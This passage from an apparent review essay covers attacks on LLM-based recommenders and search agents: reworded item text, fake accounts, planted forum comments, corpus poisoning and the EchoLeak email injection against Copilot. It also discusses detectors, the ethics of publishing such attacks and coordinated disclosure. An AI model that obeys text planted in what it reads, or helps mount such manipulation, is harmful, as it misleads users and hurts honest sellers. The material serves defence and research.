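| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | None | 9% | 0.7 places | 10% |

A fluent rewrite by a seller with no access to the ranking model could work better than optimised strings from an attacker with a full copy of it. The strings did badly partly because the attacker didn't know the instructions the platform gave the model. Every fluent method produced text with lower perplexity than the original, so a perplexity filter would let it through.

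The second model flagged few of the authoritative rewrites, and most of those had not helped the item, so removing them reduced the average gain by only 6%. A list of promotional words caught 74% of the rewrites that combined several styles but 31% of the authoritative ones. Filters also need a new threshold for each catalogue. With a threshold that flagged 5% of the original descriptions in four of the datasets, the second model flagged 43% of those in the fifth.

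These were offline tests on short lists. GPT-4o-mini was harder to influence than Llama, and the newest model tested is well behind those now in use. The results also depend heavily on how researchers score an attack. One set of attack texts produced an average gain equivalent to 2.3 places out of ten under its creators' own scoring script, but less than half a place under the shared one.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined reworded item titles with fake accounts equal to 2% of users in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*. Their attacker saw a fifth of the data and knew neither the model nor its instructions. On Amazon beauty products, the rate at which five very unpopular items reached users' top ten recommendations rose nearly fourfold, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. If those rates applied to all 40,226 users, about 16 people would see a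 promoted item instead of four, and the attacker would need about 800 fake accounts. On a dataset of book ratings, the promoted items never reached anyone's top ten.

### When sales language counts as an attack

Many of the rewrites in *GEO-Bench* read like ordinary product copy. Sellers have always tried to make their products sound good, so a platform that banned every description written to sell would have to remove most of its listings.

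In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a single sales sentence is worth when a language model chooses between products. They showed the model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the sentences looked equally effective at equal prices, with the product chosen at least 95% of the time in each case, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

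The sentences included "Recommended by audio experts" and a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product. If such a claim is true, a shopper might well want to know it, and it is sensible for a model to give it some weight. But the wording is the same when the claim is false and the seller is deceiving people. In another test, one product's description said that nine out of ten buyers keep it, and the other's said that one in ten returns it. The positive version was worth one of the largest price increases, although both state the same fact and few people would call a seller's choice of the positive wording an attack.

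Small edits to a product's description can also change what AI agents buy in a more realistic shop. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store where AI agents chose among eight products, then had another AI system revise one product's description using sales data. A single revision significantly raised the product's share of purchases in 25% of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. The paper presents the revision as a seller's strategy, but a security paper could describe the same edit as manipulation.

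A change in ranking is therefore not enough to show that an attack took place. Platforms have better grounds for action when a claim is false, when the text no longer describes the item, or when the text gives instructions to the ranking model. Platforms can check some claims without analysing the language. For instance, they can use their own sales records to check whether a product is a best-seller, but an endorsement by unnamed experts is much harder to verify.

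### A detector for altered item text

*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) describes a detector built from a language model and a set of written rules. During training, the detector is given a genuine text and an altered one and must identify the altered one. After several mistakes, a language model compares them and revises the rules. To check a new text, the detector uses the revised rules and a few similar labelled examples.

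The researchers tested the detector on item titles altered by six published methods, which range from typos and stray punctuation to complete rewrites. The table compares it with three other detectors.

| Detector | Amazon: attacks caught | Amazon: false positive rate | Yelp: attacks caught | Yelp: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Language model with a simple instruction | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
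| Smaller model trained on labelled examples | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

GuardAgent was clearly the best of these, but half of the texts in the test were attacks. At its Amazon rates, it would flag about 30,000 genuine titles and catch 88 altered ones in a catalogue of 1,000,000 items with 100 altered titles. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences, because a false alarm can hurt an honest seller. A platform could keep that workload manageable by checking only recently changed titles.

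The detector performed worst on attacks that replaced individual words with similar ones, especially in Yelp's varied business names. It caught every instance of one type of attack that wasn't in its training data, but the published example looks easy to spot because it is full of exclamation marks and openly tells the model to ignore its instructions. The researchers didn't test an attacker who adapts to the detector. GuardAgent also reads only item text, so it would miss every fake account described above.

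### From public datasets to real platforms

Outsiders know little about how well the largest platforms would resist these attacks. Xing, He and Li (2026) point out in *The Like Trap* that commercial platforms keep their exact algorithms secret, so outsiders generally don't know which methods they combine. Research with industry co-authors doesn't necessarily fill this gap. Half of *AlignPoison*'s authors work at Meta, but its experiments used only public datasets, so they provide no evidence about Meta's own recommenders.

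*PromoGuardian* (2025) gives a partial view from inside a retail platform, though it covers abuse of promotions rather than recommendations. The platform's fraud labels came from reported cases and an existing automated classifier. Most of the users the new detector wrongly flagged had bought at the same time as others or ordered a few products from the same shop. Of the fraudsters it missed, 85% worked in groups of fewer than ten. Missing such small groups is worrying for recommenders, since Mao and colleagues' attack had some effect with only five accounts.

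Mao and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about large commercial platforms. Their experiment left out bot detection, checks on the timing of activity and the cost of creating accounts. Public datasets also lack the payment and device records that a platform could use to link fake accounts. A detector that fails on public data might therefore do better with a platform's own records, and the platform might be able to use them to stop attacks that succeed on public data.

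It is also unclear how the number of fake accounts an attacker needs grows with the size of the platform. Mao and colleagues calculate that 0.05% of a platform with a million users would be 500 accounts, but that assumes the attacker needs the same percentage on platforms of every size. In the example of the ten fake ratings, the effect depended on how many genuine ratings the item already had, not on the size of the site. Experiments on public data may understate the risk to new items. Before running their experiments, both Mao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues removed items with fewer than five recorded interactions, which are the items that a handful of fake ratings would affect most.

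## Weighing the benefit of publication against the risk of misuse

An attack paper reaches both defenders who could stop the attack and attackers who could carry it out. It leaves users safer if defenders gain more from it than attackers do, which can vary even between two attacks on the same system.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to weigh the benefit of publication against the risk of misuse. They wrote in response to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back its larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on ideas from that field. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a fake news generator, arguing that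 malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to understand the attack. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, compared releasing his team's language model to information security research. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published the result to show that withholding it was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that such arguments often hold for software flaws, but they doubt that anyone can apply the same arguments to AI without checking each step.

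### What attackers gain

Publication gives little to an attacker who would have gained the knowledge anyway, a situation Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Authors should consider the chance that attackers will work out a method themselves or learn it from one another. But Shevlane and Dafoe want authors to ignore the chance that another research team will publish the same thing, because if every team publishes on the grounds that a rival is about to, dangerous work always comes out without anyone having decided that it should. They want authors to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make about this kind of work.

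Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, describe the opposing view that if people want a technology badly enough, some other group will probably build and release it, so holding back achieves little. That may be true of a single decision, but it is a better argument for agreeing on a policy with rival teams than for publishing first. The rule also excludes only appeals to publication by other researchers, so an author may still point out that marketing agencies already sell a method.

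Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attack requires, while others describe attacks that still require money, data or further expertise. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, since they can learn what to avoid from a description of a detector.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A competent programmer at a spam company could gain a lot from a paper on poisoning retrievers, but a state agency with its own research staff may gain little, as may a shopkeeper who can't follow the paper. The zone shifts with what researchers release, because a new insight helps even very skilled people, while working code mostly helps less skilled ones. The argument that the most capable attackers already know everything therefore overlooks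 the attackers whom publication would help most.

### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already know what a paper reports. They can get an idea for a safeguard from it, or only a warning of a problem. A warning helps them little if a technology can be misused in only one obvious way, but it helps more if a system has many hidden weaknesses and they can't tell which of them matter.

A warning protects people only if somebody then works on a fix, the fix is effective, and it reaches the systems at risk. Software vulnerabilities generally meet all three conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

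Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in locks. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He saw no simple, fully effective remedy except giving up master keys, and every building would have had to change its own locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the publishing habits of computer security, where flaws are easier to fix than they are in locks.

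This comparison covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents or wider effects such as unemployment. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out the other benefits of open science, such as faster progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper that slightly increases misuse may still be worth publishing.

### Why openness may protect less in AI

Many misuses of AI exploit the way people deal with one another, which cannot be patched like software. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone to get money from a company. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, which is normally useful. Telling everyone to distrust familiar voices would do some good, but it would also make ordinary calls harder.

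Shevlane and Dafoe argue that detection doesn't solve the problem either. When Grover's developers used a detector to discard the fake articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many examples of them. Even a good detector may be impractical, because a company trying to catch cloned voices might have to monitor all its calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones.

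They add that the defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, who are the people most likely to find a weakness on their own. Attackers would then learn more from publication than defenders would. They tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will aid misuse more than it helps prevent it, and that this will happen more often than in computer security.

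Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, goes further in favour of restraint. He assumes that some people will always try to exploit whatever is technically possible, and he expects "deskilling", in which ready-made tools reduce the expertise they need. He says authors should judge how large and how near the harm is, how much skill the misuse would take, and whether anyone would notice it. He also grades availability in eight steps, from a bare idea through pseudocode and trained models to a finished product, so authors can describe an attack without releasing the means to run it.

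### The best replies

The strongest reply in favour of publishing attacks on search systems uses Shevlane and Dafoe's own factors. A fix spreads easily when one organisation can impose it, and a handful of companies run the search engines and assistants that most people use. Some retriever flaws also resemble software bugs in that they can be fixed without changing how people communicate. For example, capping the length of vectors almost entirely stopped the 2023 attack on Contriever.

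The reply is weaker for the thousands of smaller organisations that run their own systems, because nobody can send a patch to all of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that by February 2025 one small open retriever, MiniLM-L6, had more than 300 million downloads and appeared in over 70,000 code projects. An operator who switches to a different retriever generally has to convert the whole corpus into new vectors, which takes more work than installing an update.

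But those smaller organisations are also a reason to publish. A company with three engineers and a RAG system is unlikely to discover corpus poisoning on its own, so the argument that defenders already know about the attack applies mainly to the largest firms.

Keeping strong attacks private can also make defences look better than they are, as the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke suggest. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that earlier studies of retrievers often used weak attack methods, and often tested them on Contriever, which turned out to be unusually vulnerable. An operator relying on such results could underestimate the risk because the attacks were weak, or overestimate it because their own retriever is harder to attack than Contriever.

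Secrecy also has dangers. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that less openness could concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy research groups and nations. In search, the companies that sell the answers might be the only ones who know how easily others can manipulate those answers, and they would have little reason to tell anyone. Whittlestone and Ovadya think a trusted process for deciding what to publish would help, because laboratories could not then cite misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. They also point out that delaying publication can make a real difference if defenders use the time.

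These replies show that "AI research" is too broad a category for assessing attacks on retrieval. That is consistent with Shevlane and Dafoe, who expect the balance to vary from case to case. The table applies the factors to two attacks from earlier sections. Its entries are judgements, and an author with better information might reach different ones.

| | Optimised passages (Ben-Tov and Sharif) | Promotional forum comments (Zhang and colleagues) |
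|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Most spammers probably would not | Yes, agencies already sell it |
| Can attackers use it? | Only with a copy of the retriever, computing power and a way into the corpus | Anyone with an account can try |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | Large search companies probably would, small operators probably not | Some moderators had already noticed it |
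| Is there a fix? | Partly, through the choice of retriever and limits on vector length | No complete one that keeps honest forum advice |
| Can the fix spread? | Each operator has to make its own change | A few AI companies could act for most users |

Both columns contain reasons for and against publication. The optimised passages are easier to defend against than the forum comments, but attackers can learn more from the paper about them.

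### Testing the reasons authors give

Authors seldom go through such a list. Jachim, Sharevski and Pieroni (2021), in *"TL;DR:" Out-of-Context Adversarial Text Summarization and Hashtag Recommendation*, presented a tool that gives news summaries a political slant, and they complained about the "boilerplate" on responsible disclosure in papers of this type. A reason for publishing is boilerplate if it would fit any attack paper equally well. To be useful, a reason must depend on claims that could turn out to be false.

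| Reason for publishing | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | People who can act did not know about the attack and are likely to hear of it | Defenders already knew, or can do nothing with the warning |
| Help to defenders | Somebody can use the results to choose, build or test a safeguard | The results help attackers evade safeguards more than they help anyone build them |
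| Attacks already under way | Documented cases of the same method | The paper makes the method cheaper or stronger, or brings it to new people |
| Likely rediscovery | Attackers have found similar methods without help from researchers | Only other researchers could have found it |
| Structural flaw | Serious attempts at repair have failed or cost too much | A cheap repair works |

Ben-Tov and Sharif write that disclosure lets people make informed decisions about using dense retrieval, including whether to trust the sources in a corpus. Zhong and colleagues had already shown that planted passages could fool retrievers, so the new information was how strong the attack could be. For queries on a single theme, planting a tiny share of the corpus was enough to fool the retriever, and when the attack targeted one known query, the planted passage consistently ranked first. An operator who had dismissed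 the earlier work as impractical would have a reason to reconsider, but the ethics statement offers no evidence that such operators read computer security papers.

Helping defenders is the best of Ben-Tov and Sharif's reasons for publishing, because the paper itself contains some of that help. They tested nine retrievers and found that those using the inner product were more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity. Models whose vectors crowd into one region of the space also tended to be more vulnerable. An operator can use both findings to choose a retriever without running the attack.

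They also describe the attack as a tool for measuring robustness and a starting point for further research. It can serve both purposes, but attackers can also use it to measure their own success. The attack takes a lot of computing power, which should put off casual users. But Ben-Tov and Sharif found that finished passages carry over to other corpora and other sets of queries, so one skilled attacker could make passages for many unskilled ones. Shevlane and Dafoe have this risk in mind when they ask how readily attackers share. An author could make the case for publishing the attack as a robustness and research tool much stronger by naming an operator who has used the work to change or test a system.

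In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues say that people outside research already manipulate AI search through user-generated content. They cite press reports about brands trying to influence chatbots and about chatbots repeating sanctioned Russian propaganda. Better evidence has appeared since, including the Chinese network that GEOHUNTER traced, so the claim is well supported for promotional posts in general.

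It is less clear that existing attackers already knew what the study reports. It measures how many questions one forum page can affect and how little text that takes, and a seller who had never considered planting comments might find those figures encouraging. Ben-Tov and Sharif don't defend publication by arguing that attackers already knew their method. Forum spam would not support that argument in their case, since people who post promotional comments may not know how to optimise a passage against a retriever.

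One argument for publishing an attack is that others would probably discover it anyway. Neither ethics statement relies on this argument, though it was popular in the GPT-2 dispute. The Brown students showed that people with graduate training could copy a model whose method OpenAI had described, but not that they, or a disinformation agency, would have thought of it unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise note that many groups may be able to rebuild a system from a paper, while very few could have had the original insight. For attacks that use forum comments, independent discovery has largely happened already. A moderator quoted in PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) described agencies that had worked out for themselves which kinds of thread language models favour.

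Zhang and colleagues also argue that the weakness comes from a basic trade-off. Reading forums makes an agent's answers more useful but also exposes it to manipulation. They hope that measuring this trade-off will lead to agents that are more transparent about their limits.

Zhang and colleagues' own test of the trade-off is less clear-cut than their ethics statement. They blocked eight sites that carry user-generated content and ran the 176 questions through Co-STORM again. The agent retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and the quality of its reports, as scored by another language model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They note that these scores mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes, so they may miss the loss of first-hand advice. That is plausible, but they still haven't measured the large loss they argue blocking would cause. They also estimate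 that having a language model check only the user-generated text would add 7–11% to an agent's model calls. A partial fix that needs fairly little extra computation may therefore exist, though they report no test of how many planted comments it would catch.

On Shevlane and Dafoe's account, a flaw that nobody can fix counts against publication, because defenders gain little from knowing about it. An author who cites a structural flaw as a reason to publish therefore has to explain what people will do with the knowledge if they can't fix the flaw. They might rely less on the system, or an AI company might label claims that come from a forum. Without a response like these, the argument supports withholding the paper at least as well as publishing it.

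The reasons for publishing can also weaken each other. If attackers already use a method widely, defenders have probably noticed, so the paper does less to raise awareness. Similarly, an author who claims that existing filters would catch the attack implies that defenders need little help.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

A rough calculation shows how much a fix has to achieve to make up for the extra misuse. All the numbers here are invented.

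Suppose an attack causes one unit of harm a month for M months, and without publication no fix ever comes. The total harm is then M. Publication raises the monthly harm by a share u from the start, but after T months it also produces a fix that removes a share f of the harm. Publication lowers the total if

(1 + u) [T + (1 − f)(M − T)] < M.

The expression in brackets covers T months at full strength and the remaining M − T months at reduced strength. The factor in front accounts for the extra misuse.

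Take a period of 24 months, a fix after three months and a 50% increase in harm. If the fix removes 60% of the harm, the total is

1.5 × (3 + 0.4 × 21) = 1.5 × 11.4 = 17.1,

which is well below 24, so publication helps. If the fix removes only 10%, the total is

1.5 × (3 + 0.9 × 21) = 1.5 × 21.9 ≈ 32.9,

and publication makes things worse.

Solving for f gives the smallest fix that makes publication worthwhile:

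f > [u / (1 + u)] × [M / (M − T)].

The table gives this threshold for a period of 24 months.

| Extra harm from publication | Fix after 3 months | Fix after 6 months | Fix after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12% | 18% |
| 50% | 38% | 44% | 67% |
| 100% | 57% | 67% | No fix is enough |

When publication adds little harm, even a weak or late fix offsets it, so it matters a lot whether attackers already have the method. When publication doubles the harm, a fix that takes a year can't offset the increase within the period, even if it works perfectly. A longer period helps only if the fix is strong enough. If publication increases harm by 50%, the fix must remove more than a third of the new total, or harm will never fall below its original level.

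The share f depends on how widely a fix is adopted as well as how well it works. If a change to retrievers stops 99% of attacks, but the operators who adopt it account for only 40% of the harm, it removes only about 40% of the total. That is barely above the 38% threshold for a fix after three months. An author can easily overlook adoption, because a laboratory test of a safeguard measures only how well it stops attacks.

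### What the calculation leaves out

This result depends heavily on the assumption that no fix comes without publication. Suppose defenders would have found the same 60% fix on their own after nine months. Harm without publication would then be 9 + 0.4 × 15 = 15, which is lower than the 17.1 with publication. In this example, publishing helps only if defenders would otherwise have taken longer than about 12.5 months. Large search companies study their own spam, so there is a serious possibility that they would find the fix sooner than that.

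Reporting the attack privately to the operator may be a third option. If this produced the same fix just as quickly, with no extra misuse, the total harm would be 11.4, less than from either publishing or staying silent. But this assumes that the operator acts without public pressure and that one operator can protect everyone affected.

A fix can also become less effective over time. Suppose the 60% fix holds for six months, then removes only 20% once attackers adapt. The total with publication is then 1.5 × (3 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.8 × 15) = 26.1, which makes publishing a bad decision even though it seemed a good one. An author who estimates f by testing against unchanged attacks has probably set it too high.

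Authors don't know f in advance. If they think values of 60% and 10% are equally likely, the expected total is about 25, which is slightly worse than not publishing, even though the better outcome alone would strongly favor publishing.

Counting harm in a single unit can also hide differences in severity. Publication might produce more bad restaurant recommendations and fewer dangerous medical ones, and a simple total could not distinguish that from the reverse. Fixes have drawbacks too, since a forum that deletes promotional comments will delete some honest ones. The comparison also leaves out the scientific benefits that Shevlane and Dafoe set aside.

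This formula leaves out too much to settle a close case. It is more useful for finding where two people disagree. For example, a colleague might accept an author's estimate of u but think the fix will reach one operator in ten. They can then look for evidence of how many operators it will reach.

### What followed the Cornell draft

The Cornell study gives a rare view of what happened after publication. Journalists picked up the draft in June 2026. 404 Media interviewed two of the researchers for *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, and Help Net Security reported in *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* that a comment written in seconds could influence AI research tools. The study raised awareness, but nobody knows how many of the articles' readers were defenders.

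404 Media's article changed some details from the draft. It reported that research agents cite user-generated content in roughly half of all queries, but the corresponding figure in the draft, 48%, was the highest share of questions on one topic for which an agent retrieved the same page. The article also introduced the agents as the technology behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search, although the team had tested the attack only on three open-source agents. A reader could conclude that the attack was proven against products on which nobody had tried it. That might alarm users more than the evidence justifies and encourage sellers.

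Zhang and colleagues also write in the revised paper that after the draft became public, some Reddit communities observed similar attacks and had to change how they moderate. They cite Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026), which concerns one forum, r/biohackers. The forum has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. Its moderators said companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy were using the forum to influence AI answers. The moderators stopped accepting separate new posts on both subjects and moved the discussion into weekly threads.

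The dates suggest that the restriction was not a result of the study, though a reader of the revised paper could think it was. According to PPC Land, the moderators announced the restriction in late May, and Koebler's article appeared on 3 June. When 404 Media covered the Cornell study later that month, it mentioned the restriction as something it had already reported, so press coverage of the study can't have prompted it.

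The draft is also an unlikely cause. In their published explanation, the moderators blame the companies' posts and a flood of AI-written text, and don't mention any research. One moderator told Koebler they had already tried many ways to control the problem with Reddit's own tools. According to PPC Land, commercial efforts of this kind had begun by early 2025, so the study did not start them.

The episode supports the ethics statement's claim that attacks were already under way. It is better evidence than the press reports cited there, because the moderators were describing the same method on the same platform. It does not show that publication helped or that it caused attacks. Some defenders had found the problem without the researchers' help, which weakens the awareness argument for this group. News of the moderators' trouble then reached the researchers and prompted their experiment on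 supplements.

The forum's response is only a partial fix because it does nothing about promotional comments in older threads, which search engines may still return. It also restricts members who had honest questions about peptides, and one moderator worried about punishing people who had done nothing wrong. Reddit told 404 Media that it had been removing manipulated content for 20 years and had recently announced checks on suspicious automated accounts. It announced those checks before the article appeared and did not attribute them to the study. None of this coverage reports a change by OpenAI or Google in response to the draft.

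Better evidence about the effect of publication would be hard but possible to get. Reddit could count promotional comments in the forums named in the study and in similar forums that weren't, before and after June 2026. It would have to apply the same detection method throughout, because moderators who have just read about an attack look harder for it and would probably delete more comments even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

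## Notifying those affected and choosing what to release

Researchers who decide to publish an attack can limit the harm by first telling the people who could stop it. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes later, usually on an agreed date. Security researchers used to call this responsible disclosure, but the industry now prefers "coordinated" because the old name made every other kind of disclosure sound irresponsible, according to *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025).

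A head start matters for defenders because attackers often act sooner. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure.

### From the first report to publication

The researcher starts by listing everyone who can act. For an attack that uses planted text, the list may include the company that runs the answer system, the developer of its retriever, the search engine that supplies the pages and the site that hosts the text. Each can do something different. For instance, the answer company can change how its model treats forum posts, but only the forum can delete a post.

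It can be difficult to find out where to report a flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. The systems also differed in which flaws they accepted. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme covers only three. A company may therefore reject a report of a real flaw as out of scope. The researcher should then ask where to send the report and keep the reply, because readers of the paper will want to know how the company responded.

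The private report must contain enough detail for the company to reproduce the problem. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, since one model may run inside many products. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. A report on planted text should also give the dates of the test, what the attacker had to know and control, and the share of all runs that succeeded. An example about an invented product is enough to demonstrate the flaw.

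The two sides then agree on a publication date. Lent and colleagues advise contacting those affected 60 to 90 days before publication. Happe and Cito describe two established policies for software. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a company 90 days to release a fix, then waits another 30 days so users can install it. The company can ask for 14 extra days, but gets only seven days in total if attackers are already using the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports on to software companies, allows 120 days.

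Researchers adopted firm deadlines because some companies used private reports to delay publication indefinitely. In the early 2000s, delays and threats of lawsuits led some researchers to publish without warning the companies first, a practice called full disclosure. When an attack is already in use, as with promotional forum comments, a long notice period also leaves users unwarned while the attacks continue.

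If the company makes a change, the researcher should test it before describing it as a fix. Answers vary from run to run, so a few attempts are not enough. Suppose the attack used to succeed in 30% of runs and now fails 20 times in a row. The 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 14%. After 100 straight failures, the bound is about 3%. The company may also have deleted the test page or blocked its exact wording without changing anything else, so the researcher should try new text on a new page, using a method the company has approved.

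The table shows an illustrative timetable for a report to one company.

| Day | What the researcher does | If there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the report and proposes publication on day 90 | |
| 7 | Checks that a person has read it | Tries another address or an outside coordinator |
| 30 | Asks whether the company accepts the finding and plans a change | Offers a demonstration on a local copy |
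| 60 | Sends the draft paper and asks for factual corrections | Records any disagreement in the paper |
| 75 | Tests the change with the original attack and an adapted one | Agrees on a short extension if a better fix is nearly ready |
| 90 | Publishes, naming who received the report and what changed | Publishes without the parts that mainly help attackers |

Authors should send the first report before they submit the paper to a conference. Lent and colleagues describe a dilemma posed by Kohno and colleagues, in which a reviewer finds that an anonymous paper reveals a severe flaw in software supported by the reviewer's employer. Telling the employer would protect users but breach the confidentiality of peer review. The dilemma might not have arisen if the authors had already told the company.

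### What 80 papers reported

Lent and colleagues examined how often research on the security of language technology follows these practices. They chose 80 peer-reviewed papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology conferences, by searching for "security" with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". Sixty of the papers are from 2019 to 2023 and 20 are from 2024. They read each paper for any discussion of ethics, misuse or disclosure, then followed the links to its code.

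Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics. Only 37% mentioned possible misuse, and none reported coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Readers had no usable code for 36% of the papers, because the link was missing or broken or the repository was empty. Authors also disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Several teams that proposed defences thought nobody could misuse them, but another warned that attackers could study its defence.

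The finding on CVD covers only what authors reported, and some may have contacted a company without mentioning it in the paper. Others had nobody obvious to contact, because they attacked small models they had trained themselves. Many attacked older public models such as BERT, and Lent and colleagues argue that these authors could still have contacted Google or Meta, which publish official versions. The survey doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also doesn't record why some authors shared no code, so it can't show how many withheld it as a precaution.

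A sample of published papers misses the most cautious researchers, who reported attacks privately and never published them. It also can't show whether a company fixed anything or whether anyone misused a paper. The survey left out preprints and the main security conferences, where habits may differ. It covers its own field well, since 70 of its papers come from about 200 on language-technology security at the main venues. The results are good evidence that researchers in this field rarely reported disclosure, but weaker evidence about what they did in private.

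Besides recommending 60 to 90 days' notice, Lent and colleagues advise researchers to plan for possible harm when they design a study and to state in the paper that disclosure took place. They also recommend releasing code where appropriate, because attackers will find time to rebuild an attack but busy defenders may not. Researchers who think their code is too dangerous to release should ask whether they ought to publish the attack at all.

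### Two flaws that companies fixed before publication

Lent and colleagues point to one good example from outside their sample. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could recover one layer of a commercial language model's parameters through its ordinary interface. For two older OpenAI models, this cost less than $20.

The team got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several others that a variant of the attack might affect. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the paper came out. The paper describes the method in full but omits one result, the internal size of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models, at OpenAI's request. Readers lose little because OpenAI confirmed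 the team's figure, although readers have to trust the team and OpenAI that it was right.

The flaw was relatively easy to fix because it affected few companies, and each could protect every model behind its interface with a change on its own servers. These changes made the attack harder or more expensive but did not necessarily rule it out, and the simplest remedy would have removed a feature that developers use for legitimate purposes. Another team found the same flaw at about the same time, which Carlini and colleagues take as a sign that attackers would probably have found it too. It is also a reason to keep notice periods short, since a second team might publish first.

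A more recent case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by retrieving information from their organisation's emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that could let an outsider obtain private data by sending an email. They reported it to Microsoft the same month, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. Microsoft changed its servers in May to fix the flaw, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*, and customers didn't have to do anything. The public vulnerability record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), appeared on 11 June and lists no known exploitation.

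At least 131 days passed between the private report and the public record, well beyond the 90 days that Lent and colleagues suggest. The extra time was probably justified. Customers could not have repaired Copilot themselves, so early publication would have helped attackers more than customers. The main drawback was that customers, not knowing about the flaw, could not choose to switch Copilot off in the meantime.

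Microsoft's fix covered one product, but the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he had already seen attacks of this kind in a dozen products (Willison, 2025). Any system that reads untrusted text, can see private data and can send data out is open to the same kind of attack, so a company can fix one vulnerability and still leave the underlying weakness in place.

### When no patch removes the flaw

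The promotional forum comments in the Cornell study are harder to deal with than either of these flaws. An AI company can't reliably tell them from sincere recommendations, so a researcher who waited for a complete fix would never publish.

If a flaw has no fix, researchers should not wait for one before publishing. Giving the company advance notice is still useful because it can run the attack on its own servers, correct mistakes in the draft and prepare partial measures. It helps to ask what the company will do to reduce the harm, since if asked when it will fix the flaw, it may just reply that no fix exists. The researcher can then explain in the paper what risk remains for users.

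Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a large image dataset that its creators took offline after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it. Removing the dataset didn't change the models that companies had already trained on it. But once those companies knew about the material, they could at least choose between expensive retraining and accepting the risk.

Platforms that host planted text need a separate report, even though they didn't build the AI system. A forum can look for planted posts and delete them, while an AI company can see which of the forum's threads its agent retrieves most often. The researcher can help by putting them in touch, since neither has all the information. The platform may also need the exact list of vulnerable threads, but the paper can describe them by type, because a public list would show attackers where to post.

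Many forums rely on volunteer moderators, who have little influence over the AI companies. Researchers should tell them the publication date in advance, since press coverage might lead many people to try the attack on their forums. Researchers also have to send warnings privately, because anyone can read a Wikipedia discussion page and a detailed warning there amounts to publication.

### Open models and flaws shared by many products

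Sometimes nobody maintains the vulnerable component. A university group might finish a project and stop maintaining its retriever while thousands of people still use it. Lent and colleagues recommend making a best effort to reach someone by emailing the original paper's authors or opening an issue on the site that hosts the model, such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Issues on these sites are usually public, so the first message should only ask for a private contact.

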